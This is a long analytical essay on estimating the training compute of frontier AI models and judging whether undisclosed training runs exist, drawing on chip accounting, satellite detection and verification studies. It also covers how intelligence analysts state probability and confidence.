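The central estimate is twice the threshold in every row, but with the widest range an analyst should be only modestly confident that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. That range is probably too wide. Its lower end is only about twice the compute used for GPT-3, a far weaker model from 2020. Its upper end is more than the compute used for Grok-3, which xAI trained over two years after GPT-4 on a much bigger cluster. An analyst who knows these facts can justify a narrower range than the class implies, and should record the reasons.

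### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Judging which of two training runs was larger is sometimes easier than estimating the size of either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had not published a figure for either model.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on improved post-training gets the same performance as one who spends $200 million and $2 million using the old methods.

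OpenAI could have used the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time. Epoch AI thinks the company was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Its analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding as "a big disaster".

This explains convincingly why OpenAI would have chosen a smaller run, but it relies on motive and technique rather than any new measurement. Epoch AI also warns that the tenfold saving is rough and varies between benchmarks. The conclusion covers only the final training run. If the experiments that led up to it are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

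#### How large was GPT-4.5?

Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute, apparently based on benchmark scores. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump. If OpenAI achieved that in raw compute, the run used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the benchmark estimate was too low by a factor of about 3, which is within the range of errors Epoch AI found in its own tests.

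In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated what appears to be the same run from its hardware. It assumed that the run took 90 to 165 days on a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and relied on satellite images and another group's estimate for the cluster. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. An estimate based on one site could therefore be too low, unless the clusters were next to each other.

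#### GPT-6 Astra

Much of the published material on the largest closed models of 2026 is fragmentary. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the Astra run lasted 90 to 120 days, but names no source. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 100,000 of them ran for that long at a utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5, the run would have used 5.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

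That range is no more reliable than the duration, which has no source. Much less evidence is needed to show that GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted it probably would. Even at a utilisation of 0.3, such a cluster would pass 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 31 days, so the prediction was right if OpenAI kept most of the chips busy for longer than a month.

Public remarks leave the training dates uncertain. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about that model, quotes Sam Altman as saying on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was "training right now" in Abilene, Texas, and labels the model in training as probably GPT-6. But the report that OpenAI had finished pretraining "Spud" appeared later that month, so Altman may have meant Spud.

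Trends can also help an analyst choose a prior. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. This trend is not evidence about any particular run, and it leaves out models whose compute Epoch AI cannot estimate, which are the ones most likely to be of interest here.

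### Can OpenAI's own figures test these estimates?

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He gives no FLOP, parameter, token or chip counts, so outsiders cannot directly check any of the estimates above.

Converting log-perplexity into compute would require a curve relating the two, and its shape depends on things outsiders don't know. One is the floor, the lowest log-perplexity any model could reach, which Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know either. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 used ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, that algorithms never improved, and that the distance from the floor shrinks as a fixed power of compute. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 140 times GPT-4's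 compute if the floor is 0, and about 760 times if it is 0.6.

How much algorithms improved is also unknown. Even the smaller multiple implies almost 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the top of the rough range for Astra, so better algorithms and data probably account for much of the progress.

Pachocki's graph is more useful for ranking models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 about the same as GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was therefore clearly better at predicting text than GPT-5.2, which came out later. GPT-5.2 had newer algorithms and should have done better with the same compute, so OpenAI most likely gave it less pretraining. This fits Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may not share a pretrained model, and the graph leaves out post-training.

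The measurements have other weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If nobody corrected for this, later models look worse than they are compared with GPT-4. A comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2 should be less affected, since both came after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that OpenAI admits to having little test data. As Hindustan Times explains, that data is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, and a model can be better at code than at other text.

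Microsoft has come closest to providing an outside reference point. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Microsoft also disclosed how much compute MAI-2 took, analysts could attach a FLOP figure to one point on OpenAI's scale, although that figure would reflect Microsoft's algorithms rather than OpenAI's.

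### When is a second method a second check?

Using a second method adds a check only if a mistake in the first would not carry over. DeepSeek's V3 model shows how this can work. DeepSeek gave it 37 billion active parameters and about 14.8 trillion training tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 2.788 million chip-hours that the company declared would allow 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the H800's 16-bit peak. Dividing the first by the second gives a utilisation of 33 per cent, which is in the normal range. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and against that higher peak the figure would be about half.)

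The comparison would have revealed some errors. For example, an analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion of V3's parameters would have calculated a utilisation of 600 per cent, which is impossible. But the comparison would not necessarily have revealed a lie, because DeepSeek supplied every input and could have made them consistent.

For GPT-4, agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence. SemiAnalysis also reported about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the second method, almost the same as the hardware estimate. But the figures for chips, days, parameters and tokens all reached the public through one firm's account of leaked information, and someone may have calculated one of them from the others. The match shows that the account is internally consistent, but an analyst should still count it as a single source.

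Cost figures are easy to double-count in the same way. Infobae puts the cost of the Astra run at $500 million to $1 billion, an estimate that comes from multiplying the number of chips by the reported duration and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Dividing the cost by that price gives back the original chip-hours, so it can't independently confirm the size of the run.

Benchmark scores and hardware reports are the best pair of sources to combine, because outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves and an informant who exaggerates a chip count cannot change the scores. Epoch AI combined the two for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The two methods can still share an input, since the curves relating scores to compute need reference models with known compute, and some of those values may be estimates. Epoch AI warns researchers not to use its benchmark-based figures to study how compute affects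 benchmarks, because their results would partly reflect the relationship Epoch AI assumed when it made the estimates.

When a developer states a model's compute relative to another model's, it is also easy to overlook that the two estimates are not independent. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's GPT-4 figure would put that at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although Epoch listed the model at 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that amount for an older, weaker model. If the leak about GPT-4 were wrong by a factor of two, the figure derived for Inflection-2.5 would be too, and the two estimates would still appear to support each other.

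## What does it show if no one detects a run?

Every estimate of size so far began with a report, but many suspected runs have none. The absence of a report is evidence against a run, and that evidence is stronger the more likely it is that someone would have noticed a real run and reported it.

### How far silence lowers the estimate

Bayes' rule applies to silence as it does to reports. In an invented example, an analyst again starts with a 10 per cent chance that a company has a secret run, or odds of 1 to 9. If observers would detect a real run 80 per cent of the time, the probability of silence is 0.20 if the run exists and 1 if it doesn't, ignoring false alarms. Silence therefore lowers the odds to 0.20 to 9, a probability of about 2 per cent. If observers would detect only 30 per cent of real runs, the odds fall to 0.70 to 9, or about 7 per cent.

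| Chance of detecting a real run | After silence, from a prior of 10% | After silence, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% |

The detection probability has to cover everything that must happen before the analyst hears about the run. Suppose an intelligence agency has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a run and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance of telling the public. A newspaper reader then has a 32 per cent chance of hearing about the run from the agency. The agency's own analysts can therefore infer much more from finding nothing than the reader can from the agency's silence.

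A run that began two weeks ago has left few traces, and the people who know about it have had little time to talk. An analyst should therefore recalculate as the months pass, because a year without reports is much stronger evidence against a run than two weeks without them.

### What each kind of trace can show

**Satellite images** are best at finding large buildings with unusual cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100 chips. They rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Satellite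 images also can't show who is renting the chips.

Electricity records can confirm that a site draws a large, steady load day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw such loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Utilities usually own the electricity records, so an outsider needs their cooperation.

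**Chip production and sales accounts** track chips from the factory onward. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and buildings but expect chips to be the more reliable target, partly because so few companies make them. Sales accounts can put an upper limit on estimates of how many chips a buyer has, but they don't show how the buyer uses them, and a sale to a reseller may not identify the final owner.

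**Supplier records** cover the other specialised equipment in a data centre. They can provide evidence that someone is building a data centre and help date the construction. Like contracts for power or chips, they don't show whether the capacity will be used for training or to serve customers.

**Hiring** gives weaker evidence. A group that recruits many experts in large-scale training probably intends to train something, but its job advertisements don't show when it will train or how large the run will be. A company that already employs the right people may not need to advertise.

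**Informants** are the only one of these sources that can directly explain what a computation is for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors named in developers' papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The counts probably omit many others who would know something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

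A run is much more likely to be revealed if many people know about it. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one did. With 30 people, the chance would be 14 per cent. These figures are invented, and the people on a real project are not independent, since they share an employer and often agree on whether the secret is worth keeping.

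### Finding a data centre is not finding a run

A search for unknown data centres is irrelevant to many undisclosed runs. Anthropic and OpenAI train models in data centres that outsiders already know about, so a satellite search that finds no new ones is no evidence about whether either company has started a run. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared use of a known data centre and the existence of a hidden one as separate problems, and they describe the step from locating a data centre to determining its use as large.

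Measuring a site's power consumption closely might help distinguish training from answering customers' requests, but Baker and colleagues consider this information too coarse to be conclusive. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even with substantial data on how the hardware is used, it is very hard to classify the work reliably, whether or not anyone is hiding it. A large new site, like a contract for chips, is therefore much better evidence of capacity than of any particular run.

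Harack and colleagues explain why it is much harder to prove that something doesn't exist than that it does. A company can prove that it has trained a model by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that none of its teams is training another. Their most useful remedy is to account for a finite stock, such as chips. If inspectors know the total number of chips, each one whose use they can confirm leaves fewer for an undeclared run.

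Suppose a company owns 200,000 H100s and can show what 180,000 of them did over 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the other 20,000 could have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. An inspector therefore couldn't rule out a large run, but could rule out one the size of Grok-3's if the chip count and records are right. Such an account is much more informative than a lack of reports, but outsiders rarely have access to the records it requires.

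### How good is detection today?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that governments could eventually build. The first uses security features inside AI chips. The second and third use separate devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to record physical measurements such as power draw. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and conclude that each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance on its own.

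Most of this doesn't exist yet. The hardware layers need years of research or the inspected country's cooperation, and interviews need its cooperation too. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, supplier information and open sources only as supplements, because each is too limited or too easy to defeat. Yet these are most of what a journalist or independent analyst has. The study's six layers therefore don't justify assuming an 80 per cent chance of detection in 2026.

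The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, also from 2025, reaches a compatible conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may cover that work. On these assumptions, governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. A country that monitors another without its cooperation can learn roughly what the other invests in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing.

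US policy advice suggests that this gap remained in 2026. In August, the think tank IFP recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help, and that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips. The agencies may already have methods that they don't discuss, so an outsider's estimate of their chance of detecting a run should be a wide range.

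### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Larger clusters are easier to find because they need more power, cooling, equipment and staff, and because fewer ordinary buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An investigator could check the sites above 10 megawatts one by one, but could hardly do the same for every site above 0.1 megawatts.

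The table below uses their figure of about 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined performance of 1,000 H100s). The compute column assumes a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Compute in 90 days | A run of similar size | Koopmanschap and Barten on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek's V3 | Much harder than at 10 MW |
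| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama 3.1-405B | Mostly detectable if nobody conceals it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Two thirds of Grok-3 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |

If no one detects a run, that is fairly good evidence against a very large hidden site but poor evidence against a small one. DeepSeek declared only 2,048 chips for V3, so a satellite search could easily have missed the site even if the company had made no effort to hide it. How much a lack of detection shows depends on the run in question, and "a secret run" is too vague to estimate a detection probability for.

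Records of who owns AI chips give a rough upper limit on hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder can also be traced, which would leave "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

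The limit depends heavily on how much of the remainder is traceable. If none of it were, the limit would be 4.5 million. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI knows the owners of 78 per cent of the chips but has identified the facilities that house only 15 per cent. The limit is therefore more useful for ruling out a giant cluster with an unknown owner than an unannounced one that belongs to a familiar company. However, a single hidden cluster would reach a million chips only if one organisation had obtained nearly all the missing ones, which seems very unlikely.

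The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has assumed in a scenario that a covert project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has reported finding such a project. It would fall below the limit of a million chips even if it used H100s, and at the 16-bit speeds given earlier, it would need only about 200,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Over 90 days it could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly above the top of the rough range for GPT-6 Astra.

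So chip accounts alone can't rule out the scenario, but that is a weak reason to believe it. The project would need around 500 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider even a cluster one fifth as large difficult to conceal. The missing chips show only that someone could have obtained enough hardware. To judge the project probable, an analyst would need evidence that one organisation had collected that hardware.

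### Why several channels may fail together

The chances that each method would miss a run can be multiplied together only if the methods' failures are unrelated. If satellites, electricity records and informants failed independently and each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a run, all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. Detecting nothing would then reduce a 10 per cent prior probability of a run to 1.4 per cent.

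But all three methods work better on large projects. Suppose instead that the run is equally likely to be large or small, and that each method has a 90 per cent chance of revealing a large run and a 10 per cent chance of revealing a small one. Each method still succeeds half the time overall. The chance that all three miss the run is now:

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36

If no one detects a run, the probability that one exists then falls only to 3.9 per cent, nearly three times the earlier estimate. Almost all of that is the chance of a small run, because a large one would almost certainly have been detected.

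Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, and each can catch some sites that the other misses. But their analysis shows that both become less useful as sites shrink, so an analyst who doesn't know the size of a run shouldn't treat the two as fully independent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but three of them depend on people. They warn that all three would weaken at once if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would know about each project.

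Public reporting can have the same weakness. Ten newspapers that rely on the same few insiders will all be silent if those insiders don't know about the run. To judge how informative the silence is, an analyst should count the separate ways the news could have got out and ask whether one circumstance could have blocked several of them.

### When every absence becomes proof of hiding

Someone convinced that a secret run took place can still argue that the company hid it well. That is sometimes true, so the calculation should allow for concealment. Suppose the 10 per cent prior consists of a 7 per cent chance of an ordinary undisclosed run, which observers would detect 80 per cent of the time, and a 3 per cent chance of a carefully concealed one, which they would detect 10 per cent of the time.

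| Possibility | Before | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary undisclosed run | 7% | 1.5% |
| Carefully concealed run | 3% | 2.9% |
| No run | 90% | 95.6% |

If there is a run despite the silence, it is probably concealed. The chance that a run is concealed, given that one exists, has risen from 30 per cent to about two thirds. This may be why silence can feel like confirmation to someone who already believes in the run. But the total probability of a run has fallen from 10 to 4.4 per cent, and the probability of a concealed run has also fallen very slightly. One would expect silence from a perfectly hidden run and also from no run at all, so silence isn't evidence for a hidden run over no run.

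The same point follows from the rules of probability. The analyst's estimate before looking must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If detecting a trace would raise the estimate, failing to detect one must lower it, at least a little. An analyst who would raise their estimate in both cases should have started with a higher one.

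A claim becomes unfalsifiable when its supporters explain away every result this way. American analysts came close to doing this over Curveball, when they speculated that a wall in satellite images was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. Predicting concealment carries the same risk. A US official claimed that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of the chips it had used, so supporters of the accusation could cite the indicators as evidence if investigators found them and say DeepSeek had removed them if investigators did not.

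To guard against this, the analyst can write down, before searching, which traces a run of a stated size should leave, by what date, and how likely observers would be to find them. A claim of concealment should also have its own evidence, such as testimony from a participant or the absence of a specific record that similar projects always have. If the claim's supporters can't name any finding that would lower their estimate, the analyst should leave the probability where the other evidence puts it.

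## How should probability and confidence be stated?

Ordinary words convey probabilities badly. In March 1951, the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

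Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning, which worried Kent more than the chairman's misreading.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to attach odds to 11 common phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and kept five steps:

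- almost certain: 93 per cent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 per cent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 per cent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 per cent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 per cent, give or take about 5

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifying it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". Kent also disliked "reportedly", because a report can be anything from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense. The House committee's claim that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips has this fault.

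### The American and British scales

Kent never got his colleagues to adopt a fixed vocabulary, but both the United States and Britain now have one. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts. The current version is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

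| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
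| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges date from January 2015. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the US intelligence community's website. The amendments attached to the directive concern training and the official who handles complaints about biased analysis, and do not change the probability scale. A list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists includes changes to other directives as late as March 2025 but no replacement for this one.

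The scales differ most just below 50 per cent. At 42 per cent an American analyst would write "unlikely" and a British one "realistic possibility", which most readers would understand quite differently. The British phrase also breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possibility", and someone without the scale to hand could misread it just as the chairman misread "serious possibility".

The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, for example from 20 to 25 per cent and from 75 to 80. They are mostly harmless, because the limits are approximate and an analyst can round to the nearest 5 per cent, which nearly always has a term. The exception is 50 per cent. In the earlier newspaper example, one report from a newspaper that rarely printed false stories gave an estimate of 53 per cent. An American analyst could call this a "roughly even chance", but a British analyst would have to round it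 up to "likely" or give the number.

The American ranges have the opposite problem. They share end points, so an event with a 20 per cent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

Analysts may not use a probability scale even when they have one. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage applied the directive's framework. He proposes four broad terms instead of seven, partly because he thinks the present scale requires judgements in steps of five percentage points. But only the two end ranges are that narrow, and four of the seven are at least 15 points wide. The low use he reports is more worrying, though it is one person's recollection.

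### Does printing the range help?

People read probability terms as less extreme than writers intend. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed this in 24 countries and 17 languages, using the probability terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Their estimates were generally closer to 50 per cent than the official definitions. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the term, the estimates moved closer to the definitions, and participants distinguished the terms more clearly.

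An online experiment with 924 people tested the American scale. Some participants saw each range in brackets after the term, others could click to open the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group saw only the words. With the range in brackets, people's interpretations agreed with the standard 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent in the control group. The table and the hover text made no substantial difference, presumably because many people didn't look at them. A glossary at the back of an assessment would probably be no more effective.

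Researchers have also built scales from how people already use probability words, instead of asking them to learn official definitions. In tests on climate science and intelligence analysis, people understood these scales better than the official ones. PHIA also chose its terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Readers misread such scales less often, but printing the range is still worthwhile because no definition can match every reader's intuition.

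### What analytic confidence adds

Analysts state their analytic confidence alongside a probability, because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. PHIA defines analytic confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations of a judgement, and analysts usually rate it high, moderate or low. British analysts choose a level after reviewing their information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. A source grade such as B2 feeds into that review, but covers only one report. Epoch AI uses "confident" differently, to describe the width of a range for a model's compute.

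Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. For example, someone could take "we have high confidence that the company is probably training a model" to mean that the run is almost certain. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, complaints from senior officials led to guidance in 2013 that separated the two, and Directive 203 adopted that guidance in 2015.

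#### What should lower confidence

Analysts should count the origins behind each judgement separately, because a long list of sources for the whole assessment can hide how few origins support its most important claim. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes such a case. The assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 public sources, but its most disputed judgement, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, depended mainly on one secret report. The CIA and FBI gave that judgement high confidence, although the assessment explained that this level generally meant good information from multiple sources. The National Security Agency chose moderate confidence, citing the limited sources and lack of corroboration.

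The review supported the NSA's position. It was ordered by a director Trump had appointed, which is a reason for caution, but the NSA had already raised its objection in 2016. The review didn't dispute the quality of the secret report and judged the assessment as a whole defensible, and the disputed judgement could still be right even if it deserved less than high confidence.

Analysts who can't tell whether two reports share an origin should say so and lower their confidence if the answer would change the estimate much. For example, SemiAnalysis and Alexandr Wang both said DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but it is unclear whether the two claims share a source.

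**Untested assumptions.** An estimate of compute may depend on a guess that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and a forecast may depend on the assumption that a company will keep to its plan. ODNI tells analysts to state such assumptions when a judgement depends on them, and to explain what would follow if they were wrong.

#### High confidence at 50 per cent, low confidence at 90

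Two invented judgements show how probability and confidence can come apart.

A company will begin a training run in March if the grid operator approves its power connection by the end of February, and otherwise not until summer. Two engineers with no link to each other have confirmed this, and it matches the company's contracts. According to its public records, the operator decided 40 of the last 80 similar applications on time, and nothing distinguishes this one from the others. The analyst therefore puts the chance of a March start at 50 per cent. The outcome is very uncertain, but the analyst has high confidence in the estimate because they understand the reasons for the uncertainty well and have little left to find out.

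An analyst wants to know whether a company has begun its next large training run. Nine of ten comparable companies had begun theirs by the same point after a release, so the analyst estimates 90 per cent. That estimate is reasonable, but the analyst should have low confidence in it, because there are no reports about this company and nobody has tested whether the ten are a fair comparison.

The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to write that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow and then declare low confidence in that judgement. It also points out that the same factors, such as source quality, affect both the probability and the confidence level.

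A probability near 100 per cent is hard to justify when confidence in the evidence is low. Suppose an analyst has a single leak, thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is sound, and would give its claim a 50 per cent chance without it. The estimate should be 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90. To reach 95 per cent, the analyst would need to think there is a 90 per cent chance that the leak is sound, which is high for one unverified document. An analyst who writes "almost certain" with low confidence has therefore often set the probability too high.

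The same calculation shows why readers shouldn't lower a 90 per cent estimate just because confidence in it is low. The estimate already accounts for the chance that the leak is false, so reducing it to 75 would count the same weakness twice. Low confidence means the estimate could change, which is a reason to look for more evidence before making a decision that would be hard to undo.

### How far could new information move the estimate?

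Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue in *Analytic Confidence* that a single confidence level is too vague because it mixes three things: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change that estimate. Each can vary while the probability stays the same, and each affects decisions differently.

An estimate should be stated along with how far it could move, because two estimates of 50 per cent can call for different decisions. In the power-connection example, no inquiry open to the analyst would change the figure much before the operator decides, so there is nothing to gain by waiting except the outcome itself. Suppose instead that a 50 per cent estimate of a secret run depends on whether a supplier delivered chips to a certain building. The supplier's records are due next week and will move the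 estimate to either 90 or 10 per cent, with equal chances. An official deciding whether to open an investigation should probably wait for the records if a week's delay would do little harm.

An analyst who writes only "50 per cent, moderate confidence" leaves the official to guess whether new evidence could change the estimate. The analyst can explain in one more sentence what evidence might arrive, when, and what the estimate would then be.

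In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. In one experiment, each of the three had a different effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty consistently distinguished the three when making political forecasts. These results are encouraging, but analysts working under a deadline may not separate the ideas as well as participants in an experiment.

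### Words or numbers?

Even if readers need the range beside the word, PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent could look more precise than it is. Kent met the same objection from one of the colleagues he called the "poets", who accused him of giving language "a bogus precision".

The analyst can give a rounded figure or a range, as the standards do in defining each term, even though nobody can distinguish a 63 per cent chance of a secret run from a 64 per cent chance. Leaving out the number doesn't stop readers from forming their own, as the board's spread from 20 to 80 per cent shows. Nor does it make the judgement less subjective, because the underlying intelligence data may be missing, biased or deliberately misleading (Dhami, 2018, *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty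 in intelligence analysis*).

Words can also suggest something the analyst didn't intend. Kent noticed that calling an important event "improbable" when it has a 30 per cent chance sounds much more dismissive than the figure warrants. A reader who might want to prepare for a 30 per cent chance of a secret run may stop worrying if told only that it is "unlikely". Combining hedges can also lower the implied probability. Kent calculated that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75 per cent, "we believe it likely" would mean odds of worse than 3 to 2.

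A practical drawback of numbers is that people repeat them without the explanation. Kent's office once had to produce a table based on little more than assumptions, and it printed a warning across the table in red in case someone separated it from the text. A newspaper that reported a 35 per cent probability of a secret run would be even less likely to include the reasons. For most assessments, it is best to give a standard term followed by its range and a rounded best estimate. Readers can take in the term quickly, then use the number to check the judgement or make calculations.

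### How accurate are forecasts made this way?

The charge of false precision would be more serious if analysts' probabilities bore little relation to what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested this by comparing outcomes with 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made in its ordinary work over about six years. Policy Options gives an example in which the analysts judged it "very unlikely", coded as 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

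The study of Canadian analysts measured their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is good if the analyst gives clearly higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who always forecast the long-run average would have perfect calibration but no discrimination. The Canadian analysts did very well on both. Their main error was underconfidence, with probabilities closer to 50 per cent than their knowledge justified. Even so, they seldom gave probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent.

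*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found much the same in a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, but only 2,013 of them could be coded as probabilities and scored. If the other 44 per cent included many of the vaguest forecasts, as seems likely, the good results apply only to the analysts' clearer forecasts.

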